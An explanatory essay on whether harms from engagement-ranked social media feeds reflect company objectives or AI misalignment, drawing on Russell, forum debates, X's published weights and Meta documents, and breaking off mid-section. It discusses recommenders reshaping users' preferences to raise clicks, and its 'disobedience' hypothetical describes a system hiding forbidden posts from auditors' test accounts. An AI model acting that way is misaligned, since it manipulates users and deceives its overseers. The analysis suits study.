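# Engagement ranking in social media feeds: company objective or AI misalignment?

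## Did social media feeds fail their owners or serve them?

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that a person sees on opening a service such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok. There is far more material than anyone could look through, so software chooses and orders what each person sees. Engineers call this software a recommender system or, in a feed, a ranking system. The company that builds and runs the feed, its operator, sets the objective, which is the quantity the system should maximize. The technique dates from the mid-1990s. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, one of the earliest systems, GroupLens, asked readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, to rate posts with a single keystroke, and used the ratings to predict which other posts each reader would rate highly. Operators have since moved from ratings to engagement, meaning the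 clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time that people produce by using the service.

Critics blame engagement ranking for harm to users and to public life, and some AI researchers treat the feeds as an AI system that has already gone wrong. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an algorithm designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He argues that the algorithm can get more clicks if, instead of just showing people what they like, it works to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he writes, so the algorithm gets more clicks by moving people towards extremes. He names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

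Whether a ranking system learns to change readers' tastes depends on how far ahead its training counts clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader with mixed tastes clicks on 50 of every 100 posts and a reader with one-sided tastes clicks on 60. Suppose also that 100 strident posts would make the mixed reader one-sided, but that the reader would click on only 45 of them. Over three batches of 100 posts, catering to the reader's existing tastes brings 150 clicks, while changing them brings 45 + 60 + 60 = 165. Training that counts clicks weeks later will favour changing the reader's tastes, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Training that counts only the next click will not, because 45 is less than 50.

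Russell uses the feed to support a wider thesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that giving a machine a fixed reward function, a precise statement of what it should achieve, will inevitably lead to misaligned AI, because nobody can list and weigh every goal and exception that people care about. Alignment means agreement between what an AI system pursues and what some party wants, and much of the dispute over feeds comes from not naming that party. When Russell wrote his book, arguments about misalignment leaned heavily on thought experiments and small laboratory tasks. The feed was a commercial product with billions of users, and Russell invited his readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

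Russell has kept using the example. In a statement to the US Senate, he listed recommender systems that gradually modify people's preferences and personalities among the risks from existing AI. In his BBC Reith Lectures, as Computing's *Social media* reported, he claimed that social media algorithms had outdone every dictator in history at changing what people take in. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he is more careful about consequences, writing that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, but he still states flatly that the algorithms will learn to manipulate people.

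Readers sympathetic to Russell's worries about AI have also asked for evidence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubted that current ones do. Changing people is hard, zdgroff reasoned, so noise and the gain from showing people what they already want to click on would outweigh any gain from making them more predictable. Another participant, reallyeli, gave a simpler explanation, that people click on extreme political content and so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. In the invented numbers above, this would mean that the strident posts draw 55 clicks at the outset instead of 45. A system that considers only the next click would then choose them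 too, and the change in the reader would be a by-product that played no part in the choice.

### The account in which feeds obeyed their owners

Both explanations leave open whether the company got what it wanted. On a rival to Russell's account, it did, and its goal was the problem. This disagreement appears in the comments under *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019), an essay on the same forum. Vendrov and Nixon complained that companies optimise the largest recommender systems for measures that are easy to collect and improve, such as clicks and time spent, but that track only weakly what users care about. They wanted researchers to work on better systems, partly for users' sake and partly as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). They guessed that robustly aligned recommenders might solve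 1 to 10 per cent of that larger problem.

If aligned recommenders were cheap to build and profitable to run, some company would already be running them. Vendrov and Nixon considered three possible reasons why none was. The systems might not be worth much money, they might be very hard to build, or they might be a public good, in which each company invests too little because its rivals would share the benefit. Vendrov and Nixon settled on a mixture of the last two, and predicted that companies would invest heavily once somebody had shown that aligned systems were practical and profitable. They gave about a 30 per cent chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

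One commenter wrote, "This is not a research problem, it's a coordination / political problem," and argued that the algorithms already do what their creators intended, which is to maximise engagement. On this view, Vendrov and Nixon passed too quickly over the possibility that a better feed is not worth much to the company that would have to run it. Another commenter, William S, who later worked on OpenAI's alignment team, raised a milder version of the objection. Advertising may be the only good way to pay for recommenders, and it gives a company a reason to keep people on the service as long as possible. Or each service may have a monopoly over its own content and face no pressure to improve. Either way, starting new organisations might do more good than more research.

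Ivan Vendrov replied to William S that research was the bigger bottleneck. He cited Twitter's call for research on measuring the "health" of its conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. He believed that most companies, if given a well-validated measure of value to the user, would start optimising for it even if that somewhat reduced short-term growth or revenue. He also doubted the monopoly explanation, because the services compete fiercely for people's time, and thought a monopoly might even behave better.

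This is weak evidence for a large claim. Twitter risked little revenue by calling for research, so the call doesn't show that it was willing to give any up. Vendrov's explanation of why Facebook offers no switch for inflammatory political news also rests partly on incentives. He supposed that 99 per cent of users would never touch the switch, so no metric would change and no engineer or product manager would have a reason to build it. But the commenter who said that the algorithms do what their creators intended gave no evidence either. It matters which position the record supports, because the remedy is better measurement if the feeds failed their owners, and regulation or new business models if the feeds served them.

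The harm itself was also in dispute. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, checked the sources that Vendrov and Nixon had linked for addiction, damaged relationships and radicalisation, and found almost nothing that tied these harms to recommender systems. Vendrov agreed that the evidence was weak and speculative. Since October 2021 the essay has carried a note saying so, and saying that its main argument does not depend much on those harms.

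In *The problem with social media is misaligned recommendation systems, not free speech*, a 2022 brief for the Brookings Institution, the academics Bullock and Korinek distinguish between direct alignment, which is whether an AI system does what its operator wants, and social alignment, which is whether its conduct benefits society at large. They write that Twitter's system seems to be directly aligned, because it is very effective at keeping users engaged, and engagement is closely tied to advertising revenue. The harm is an externality, a cost to people outside a transaction that neither party to it has reason to count. Bullock and Korinek compare it to pollution of the public's information. Professional norms restrained newspaper editors, but a recommender system has no similar norms unless somebody programs them in.

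### Principals, agents and proxies

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests or information may differ from the principal's, as when a house owner hires a builder. A feed involves several such relations. Shareholders delegate to executives, executives to product teams, and product teams to the ranking system. Users also delegate the choice of what to read to a company that they do not employ and mostly do not pay. One commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay suspected that principal–agent problems were the biggest single obstacle to better recommenders, and another blamed institutional momentum around the metrics companies use to judge themselves.

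The trouble often comes from using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, as exam marks may stand in for learning. Operators use engagement as a proxy. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on how platforms order their content, they care about engagement only as a means, and would choose retention (whether users keep coming back over months) if the two conflicted. The essay also reports that the posts with the highest predicted engagement are very often clickbait, scams or misinformation, because engagement measures immediate appeal and the most appealing items often disappoint. This pattern makes a conflict between engagement and retention likely.

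A comment by an engineer on Netflix's recommender, posted under Vendrov and Nixon's essay, shows how much depends on whom a system is meant to serve. The engineer could not say what it would mean for the recommender to be aligned with users, except that people would surely prefer its suggestions to random ones. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions and has no direct stake in hours watched, so in the engineer's view its interests diverge from its customers' only where their own spending does. A feed funded by advertising lacks even that check, because its users are not the ones who pay.

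### Four diagnoses of a harmful feed

If a feed harms its users or the public, the harm could have come about in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

The story closest to the rival account is *operator's choice*: the feed maximised what the operator wanted, and the operator accepted or ignored the harm. For example, staff at a video service might find that clips of family quarrels keep teenagers watching past midnight, and an executive might leave the ranking as it is because late-evening advertising sells well. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon's *Recommender Systems II* explain the motive: an operator's expected revenue from an item rises with the probability that the user picks it multiplied by what the operator earns from it. If a user would pick a friend's photo 10 per cent of the time and a sponsored video 6 per cent of the time, the operator does better with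 the video if it earns more than about 1.7 times as much. To establish operator's choice, an investigator would look for memos showing that decision-makers knew of the harm, and above all for occasions when they had a remedy, learned what it would cost, and turned it down.

*Metric error* means that the operator asked for a proxy that failed the operator's own goals. Suppose a photo-sharing company wants people to be using its app a year from now. A year is a long time to wait for a result, so the staff tell the ranking system to maximise taps. Misleading captions get tapped, so they fill the feed. Taps rise, but people grow tired of the captions and fewer of them open the app the following year, which hurts the company too. Long-running experiments could reveal this error if engagement went up while retention or revenue went down. The operator's response could also reveal it, since a company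 that has hurt itself by mistake has every reason to change the metric once it finds out. Vendrov and Nixon's complaint that clicks track users' interests poorly would not establish metric error, because a measure can fail users and still serve the company well. *Ranking by engagement* reports mixed evidence. Users with engagement-ranked feeds show consistently higher long-run retention than users with unranked ones, which suggests that the proxy broadly works for the operator. However, low-quality posts typically hurt retention, and platforms often add other signals to correct for them.

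Russell's claim is an example of an *unforeseen route*, in which the system raises the requested metric in a way the operator did not foresee, such as by changing users' preferences. A company might, for instance, ask its system for the most clicks over six months. The system shows a man with a mild interest in gardening one post after another about a feud between rose growers, until he reads about little else and clicks on nearly every instalment. The company gets the clicks it asked for, but nobody there predicted that the system would get them by changing his interests.

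This diagnosis needs more proof than the others, because a change in users does not show that the change helped to select the system's behaviour. Participants in zdgroff's thread discussed how to test for this. zdgroff suggested exposing only one of two groups to a recommender, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the exposed group had become more predictable. reallyeli objected that this would not show why the system behaved as it did, and proposed offering a system a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarises those who do. If the system chose the polarising item even though it would get fewer clicks today, that would be hard to explain without Russell's mechanism. Flodorner noted that Facebook had experimented with choosing notifications by a method that gives weight to later results, where a simpler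 method would have scored only the immediate response. This matters because a system that gets no credit for users' later behaviour has no reward for changing users to gain from it. Documents showing what the operator knew also matter, because a route is no longer unforeseen once the operator learns of it, and leaving it open after that is the operator's choice.

*Disobedience*, in which the system works against its instructions, is the diagnosis closest to popular fears about AI. For example, a company might instruct its system to stop showing dieting posts to children under sixteen. The system can recognise such posts, but because they bring clicks, it keeps showing them under other labels, except to the test accounts that the company's auditors use. Unlike a system that finds an unforeseen route to its goal, this one breaks an explicit instruction. An investigator would need a record of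 the instruction and would have to rule out ordinary faults. A broken filter would let posts through whether or not they raised clicks, and it would work no better on the auditors' accounts.

Commentators disagree about whether a ranking system could disobey in any interesting sense. Shah argued that alignment concerns systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, which in his view recommenders do not. Vendrov replied that the small but growing share of recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and reward, can carry out complex and novel sequences of actions towards an objective. SamClarke, in zdgroff's thread, thought Russell's claim did not depend on intention, because training keeps whichever model scores best, even if it does so by changing users. By the same reasoning, an investigator can look for disobedience without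 first settling whether software can intend anything.

Evidence that a feed holds attention well does not show which of these explanations is correct. We would expect higher engagement under operator's choice, metric error or an unforeseen route, and also under disobedience in the dieting example. Bullock and Korinek call Twitter's system directly aligned because it keeps users engaged. This shows that the system did not simply fail at its task, but not whether engagement was what the company needed or how the system obtained it.

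One feed can also fit several diagnoses. A company might use comments as a proxy for loyalty and lose loyal users because of the quarrels that follow (metric error). The system might have raised comments partly by making some users more quarrelsome, which nobody expected (unforeseen route). The executives might then learn of both effects and keep the setting for another two quarters because advertisers are paying well (operator's choice). The diagnosis can also depend on whose goals are considered. If a product manager's bonus depends on this quarter's comments, a ranking change can get him what he wants while driving away users the shareholders want to keep. The same change is then operator's choice with respect to his goals and metric error with respect to theirs.

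## What ranking systems are built to maximise

All four diagnoses compare what a feed did with what its operator asked it to do, and operators have published a good deal about what they asked for. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote the guide *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that the large platforms rank by much the same logic and that outsiders can follow it without an engineer's training. He writes that companies discuss this logic openly at conferences but have shared very little about its effects.

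### From millions of posts to one feed

The first step is to gather candidates. Scoring every post for every user would take far too much computing, so a fast and fairly crude search cuts the pool to a few hundred. On X, formerly Twitter, about half the posts in the main feed come from accounts the user follows, according to X's *the-algorithm*, a public repository of the company's code. To find posts from other accounts, X uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each post, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's, according to the notes to its newer code (X, 2026). Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

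Next, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions on each candidate post. The May 2026 version of X's software covers fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it. Narayanan explains that the model bases these estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts, and that it measures both kinds of similarity mostly from records of past behaviour. He calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, skipping half the videos, leaves records on over half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor. Users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok.

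The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + wₙ × P(actionₙ)

P(action₁) is the predicted probability that the user takes the first action, and w₁ is the weight the operator gives that action. Signs of dislike, such as reports, have negative weights. The system then sorts the posts from highest to lowest score, usually with some adjustments, such as stopping one prolific author from filling the screen.

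Suppose post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like from a user and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while post B has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply. With a weight of 1 for a like and 5 for a reply, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, so B comes first. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A comes first. B overtakes A when a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes. The people who set the weights therefore decide the order, unless one post has the better prediction for every action, in which case it comes first whatever the weights.

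### The objectives that operators have published

YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time, which is the probability that a user clicks on a video multiplied by how long the system predicts they would then watch. Before 2012, Narayanan writes, YouTube ranked by the probability of a click alone, and clickbait thumbnails took over the site. For example, if 20 per cent of users click on a video with a lurid thumbnail and leave after one minute, its expected watch time is 0.2 minutes. If 5 per cent click on a lecture and watch for ten minutes, its expected watch time is 0.5 minutes, so the lecture ranks higher despite getting fewer clicks. YouTube's switch looks like the repair of a flawed metric, since the company dropped a measure after seeing what it encouraged, but it doesn't show whether YouTube was concerned about its viewers or its own interests.

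In a 2016 paper that Narayanan quotes, YouTube researchers wrote that they trained on what people watched, rather than on the thumbs-up button or surveys, because there was "orders of magnitude more implicit user history available". Narayanan objects that such records capture quick, automatic reactions, so the system still counts it as a success when someone dwells on an angry video and regrets it later. He makes a similar point about TikTok, which treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal. This may be why videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate there after the company lifted its limit on length.

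Twitter was the first major platform to publish its weights. It released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, but Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* (2023) that the code did not include the weights. Engineers adjust them so often that the company stores them separately, so it had to publish them separately too. Twitter had already revised the published weights once by the time he wrote, which may be why accounts of them differ. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* gives a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, while the software vendor PostEverywhere, citing the April 2023 version, gives it 13.5 times. Both give a like half the weight of a retweet, and a reply that draws a response from the post's author 75 times the weight. Even if a reply counted for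 only 13.5 retweets, a 2 per cent chance of a reply added more to a post's score (0.27) than a 50 per cent chance of a like (0.25).

These numbers are hard to read as an estimate of what users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) had tried to make such an estimate in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using data from millions of Twitter users. They noted that people may reply because they are angry, and that the usual objective leaves the designer to decide how much each action should count. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation, and assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" does not value the tweet. From that assumption, and from a comparison of randomly chosen recommendations with the algorithm's own, they estimated how strongly every other action indicated value. A retweet was stronger evidence than a reply, and a reply was stronger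 than a click. The weights that Twitter published two years later favoured replies over retweets by a wide margin, but the two scales are not strictly comparable, because a weight can also make up for the rarity of an action. Milli and colleagues' method still relies on human judgement, because someone has to choose the action whose meaning is assumed.

X has since replaced the 2023 system. On 20 January 2026 it released the code for a new For You feed, the default feed in its app, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised new versions every four weeks. A version dated 15 May added a small trained model that outsiders could run. In the accompanying notes, X claimed to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and to rely on a neural network that learns from each user's history to determine relevance. The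 notes gave the scoring formula but not the values of its weights, which are also chosen by hand.

The values came on 13 August 2026, in a much larger release that also contained the filters and the code for training the model. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), lists them. Some have counterparts in PostEverywhere's figures for 2023:

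| Predicted action | Weight, April 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Replies have lost much of their advantage. The largest positive weight that Antipov lists is 20, for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere. Quoting a post or sending it in a private message counts for 5, and following its author for 4. Muting the author counts for −58.8.

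X's ranking weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. On average, the report term therefore takes away less than half of what the like term adds. Some readers had divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction to the code on 14 August. A weight reflects both how rare an action is and how much the operator cares about it, and the number alone does not separate the two. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the release, suggests, only as a plausible explanation, that copied links may also have their weight because copying takes more effort than a tap.

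X adjusts the scores after adding them up. According to Antipov, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author, and lowers the score of each further post by the same author. It moves some posts by little-known authors towards fifteenth or sixteenth place, and a separate program rearranges the feed to make neighbouring posts less alike. These steps give up some predicted engagement, though not necessarily for the user's sake. Narayanan notes that a varied feed also protects the operator when it is unsure what the user wants at that moment.

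X has also reversed one feature of its 2023 formula. Narayanan had praised the formula for having no term for whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling, because optimising for such reactions spreads trashy posts that people can't help looking at. By May 2026 the list of predictions included pausing. On 20 October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced a model that better predicts viewing time and a search that favours posts people read to the end. He cited daily user active seconds, a measure of the time people spend on the service, but did not disclose how much influence the new models have. If X judges its rankings by that measure, the whole weighted sum is a proxy for time spent.

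### Predicting the next action and planning for later ones

These systems predict a user's response to a single post. Engineers train them by supervised learning, adjusting a model until its predictions fit millions of past cases, each consisting of a user, a post and what the user did. The calculation doesn't include what the user does next week unless someone adds it.

Reinforcement learning can include it. In a common version, the software learns a quantity called Q for each action that it might take:

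Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × (highest Q available in the next state)

The state describes the user at that moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Q of the next state depends in turn on the state after it, so a choice the software makes today can receive credit for something the user does weeks later.

Facebook used reinforcement learning for notifications, the case that came up in zdgroff's thread about Russell's claim. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) describe the company's platform in *Horizon*. The previous system filtered notifications with a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, the same kind of formula that ranks feeds. They write that it missed a notification's long-term value, because some effects appear long after the decision to send it, and its incremental value, meaning how much difference sending it made.

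The new system chose whether to send or drop each notification. Its reward increased with people's interactions and activity on Facebook and decreased with each notification sent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending brings an immediate reward of 2 less a penalty of 1, and leaves the user slightly annoyed, in a state worth 8. Dropping brings no immediate reward and leaves the user in a state worth 10. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, sending is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and dropping is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the system drops the notification. A system that counted only the immediate reward would have sent it. The annoyance is realistic, since Facebook found in a long-running test, which Narayanan mentions, that showing more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year.

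Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions for the types of notification where they replaced the old system. Facebook adjusted the threshold for sending so that the new system sent notifications at about the same rate as the old one, so the gain probably came from better choices about which notifications to send rather than from sending more. A second system, for people who manage Facebook pages, was trained on several weeks of data. Earlier models had raised these managers' activity but lowered the quality of notifications, for instance how often people clicked on them. The new one improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering quality. These are all the operator's own measures of success, and they don't show whether anyone was glad to get the notifications.

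Before training, one of Horizon's tools checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning by looking for a feature of the user's state that depends on the system's actions and helps to predict the reward. If there is none, the problem reduces to estimating the immediate return on each action. Reinforcement learning is therefore useful only where the system can change something about the user that affects later rewards, a condition that Russell's mechanism also requires. But the feature may be as harmless as whether the person opened the app yesterday, and choosing whether to send a notification offers much less scope for reshaping somebody's tastes than choosing among millions of posts. Horizon shows that an operator has used long-horizon training on its own users, but not that this training changed what they like.

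There is less public information about feeds. Gauci and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues on a recommender trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, as one sign of industry's interest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats Horizon as the clearest public account of what a live system of this kind contains, which suggests that operators have said little since. X's 2026 releases describe a feed that predicts responses to individual posts and adds up the predictions. Feeds whose operators have published less could still use long-horizon training.

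Even a system that predicts only a user's next action can be shaped by later ones, because companies test changes to it. In an A/B test, the company gives a new set of weights to a random group of users and keeps the weights if that group opens the app more often than other users do. If a set of weights gradually narrowed people's tastes and so brought them back more often, the test would favour it, and the staff who approved it would see only the rise in visits. However, Narayanan writes that companies usually cannot wait six months for a result, so a slow change in people's tastes would rarely affect the decision.

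### How far designers can foresee the results

Narayanan thinks that engineers have very little control over the effects of their systems. In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank. It multiplied a hand-programmed estimate of how much a user wanted to see a person's updates by a hand-set weight for the type of post, such as a photo, and favoured recent items. Machine learning replaced most of these settings, and the engineers kept mainly the weights on users' actions. He thinks they gave up control on principle, because they wanted the system to be neutral between kinds of content and trusted that it would learn from data what users wanted.

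The few remaining settings act on what Narayanan calls a complex system, whose overall behaviour does not follow simply from its parts. In his simulated network, a post would normally reach most users. Reducing each user's chance of seeing the post by 10 per cent hardly changed its reach, but reducing that chance by 20 per cent cut its reach tenfold. His main real example is Facebook's 2018 change of weights, which was supposed to favour friends and family but instead helped divisive posts to spread. In a smaller example, Twitter's code multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by between two and four. Narayanan explains that this did not mean two to four times the audience, because reach depends on how users respond at each stage.

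Even a patient operator would miss some effects. A/B tests rely on each user's behaviour being independent of everyone else's. A ranking change that damages elections or public health harms people in both the test and control groups, so an operator that tests honestly may still not detect the damage by comparing them.

Narayanan's account makes an unforeseen harm more believable, but only until the company's staff have measured what a new weight does.

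### What a design document can settle

Published designs are good evidence of what the operator asked for. Twitter's ranking system gave weight to replies in 2023, so following that design faithfully would mean promoting posts that provoke answers, whatever the tone of those answers. The design could therefore explain why the system showed quarrelsome posts, though it can't rule out that the system departed from its instructions.

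Motives are harder to recover. An operator might put a high weight on replies because it believes conversation is good for people, or because its tests show that people who get replies come back, and the weight alone would not reveal which. The YouTube researchers' remark about the supply of data is unusual in giving a reason. It explains why they used watching as a signal, but not what they thought watching did to viewers.

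The published code also doesn't show the ranking's effects. In 2023 Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them because releasing them would have violated users' privacy, so outsiders could not work out why a given tweet had reached a given person. X's August 2026 release goes further. Outside researchers trained and ran its scoring system before publication, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). But X supplies only synthetic data for experiments, and it has withheld the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, as Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports. X says spammers would exploit those systems. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI,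 questions whether publishing part of the code brings clarity when Grok's role in the feed is unclear.

Even a complete release would describe only the software, and the software's effects depend on how people respond to it. Researchers had to run an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users to learn whether the feed changed their political opinions, as Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes.

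## What company documents and court cases show about intent

Published code doesn't show companies' motives, and most of the public evidence about them comes from inside Meta (called Facebook until October 2021), which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave a large set of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. Lawyers suing social media companies have since obtained many more. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, most of the internal documents that jurors saw at the first Los Angeles trial in 2026 were Meta's, although YouTube was also a defendant. Outsiders know much less about how executives at other companies weighed the same questions, so the record can't show whether Meta was unusual.

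### Engagement tests and the polarisation task force

According to Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Facebook teams in the years before 2018 ran an A/B test on each new model and discarded it if engagement, measured by likes, comments and shares, fell too far. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, described this procedure to Hao. It applied to models for catching posts that broke the company's rules as well as to ranking models, so a tool for detecting hate speech could fail its test because people had been engaging with the hate speech.

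Facebook also tracked use beyond single sessions. One of its measures, L6/7, was the share of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. This is close to a measure of retention, so the company had at least one way to see whether quick reactions were driving users away.

By 2016 Facebook was also studying the harm. In a presentation that year, Monica Lee, a researcher at the company, reported that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly two features that suggested groups. The figure does not measure how many people would have found the groups without those tools.

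In 2017 Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, set up a task force to find out whether maximising engagement was contributing to political polarisation. It found that the two were correlated, and concluded that reducing polarisation would mean losing some engagement. In mid-2018 it proposed several remedies, such as suggesting a wider range of groups for people to join, and acknowledged that some were "antigrowth". Facebook did not pursue most of them, and the task force disbanded.

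Operator's choice predicts roughly this sequence, in which the company learns of a harm, learns what it would lose by fixing it, and doesn't fix it. But the correlation doesn't prove that the feed caused the polarisation, and Hao doesn't record who turned down each proposal or why. She does describe how proposals could be dropped without any executive rejecting them or deciding in favour of polarisation. Employees' reviews and pay depended on completing projects, so they learned to abandon any that met resistance from above and to work on those that leaders wanted.

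### The change to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its ranking formula while the task force was working. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family, over material from publishers and businesses. He presented the change as better for people's well-being and expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The Wall Street Journal's September 2021 reports on the Haugen documents also described a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared that people who stopped taking part would eventually stop using Facebook.

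The Journal reported that under the new points system a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or message earned thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the two people were connected. Before that adjustment, a 1 per cent chance of a substantial comment was worth 0.30 points, more than the 0.20 from a 20 per cent chance of a like. A comment earned the same points whether it was part of a friendly exchange or a quarrel.

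Facebook received complaints about its new ranking from both outsiders and its own staff. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to the company that the ranking was rewarding divisive posts instead of meaningful interactions. Facebook's own data scientists described unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had turned to more negative messages because the feed now favoured them. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own tone, but Facebook learned from the complaint that people were adapting to its formula, which no test on individual users would have revealed.

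Staff who worked on such problems proposed removing the extra weight that the formula gave to posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. By the spring of 2020 Facebook had done so for posts about civic affairs and health. That April the staff proposed a wider version to Zuckerberg. According to an internal account of the meeting, he was unwilling to adopt it if it would materially reduce the company's measure of meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said that it would gradually give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It also told the Journal that its ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

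The April 2020 decision is the best evidence in this episode that the harm was the operator's choice. Zuckerberg knew of the harm and had a remedy, but declined to extend it because of its effect on meaningful social interactions, a measure Facebook had introduced as a stand-in for well-being. If he still believed in the measure, he thought he was protecting users, and his mistake was to keep trusting a proxy that his researchers had discredited. If he valued it because it kept people active, it was working as he wanted. The account of the meeting doesn't show which was true.

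The stronger case for metric error is the weight Facebook gave to the angry-face reaction. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. A staff member warned early on that this could favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before. For about three years the company had kept a setting that made its product worse and, on its own evidence, brought it no benefit. This points to error, because a company deliberately trading harm for profit would have gained something. Facebook is still responsible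 for the delay, since it had an early warning and then confirmation a year or more before it finished acting.

Facebook did accept some remedies that reduced engagement. In a public note in November 2018, Zuckerberg showed a chart in which posts attracted more engagement the closer they came to breaking the company's rules. He proposed using AI models to detect these borderline posts so that the feed could show them to fewer people. Hao objects that this left the objective unchanged. A detection model must learn each new kind of falsehood from thousands or millions of examples, people can evade it by changing their wording, and the posts it misses still benefit from a ranking system that maximises engagement. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with the crudest version of operator's choice, because a company that wanted engagement above all else would not demote its most engaging posts.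 After that note, the company could not claim ignorance of the relationship, since its chief executive had described it himself.

Part of Hao's reporting comes close to Russell's claim that feeds change people's preferences. A former AI researcher who joined Facebook in 2018 told her that his team had confirmed in study after study that models maximising engagement increase polarisation. He said that the team could track users' positions on different issues, that the models learned to offer increasingly extreme views, and that users became measurably more polarised over time. This is one anonymous person's account of unpublished work. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't settle whether changing people's views increased the engagement the models were maximising, and the effect was no longer unforeseen once the researchers had reported it.

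The same researcher's team found that people who engaged with melancholy posts could slide into increasingly negative material, and proposed that ranking for these users should stop maximising engagement alone. He recalled that leaders were hesitant about anything that lowered engagement, even to help these users. A Facebook spokesperson could not find any documentation of the proposal. Leaders did push a project to predict, from viewers' comments, whether someone broadcasting live was about to attempt suicide. It needed no change to ranking and had a negligible effect on engagement. The researcher called it more of a publicity stunt. Facebook disputes this and says the work has identified people at risk.

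### Time targets, teenagers and an audit that never happened

Court filings show that Instagram set a target of 40 minutes of use per person per day in 2023 and planned to raise it to 46 minutes by 2026, a 15 per cent increase, according to an IBTimes report that Hindustan Times cites. These targets show that Instagram wanted people to spend more time on it, but for this to count as operator's choice, the company must also have known of the harm.

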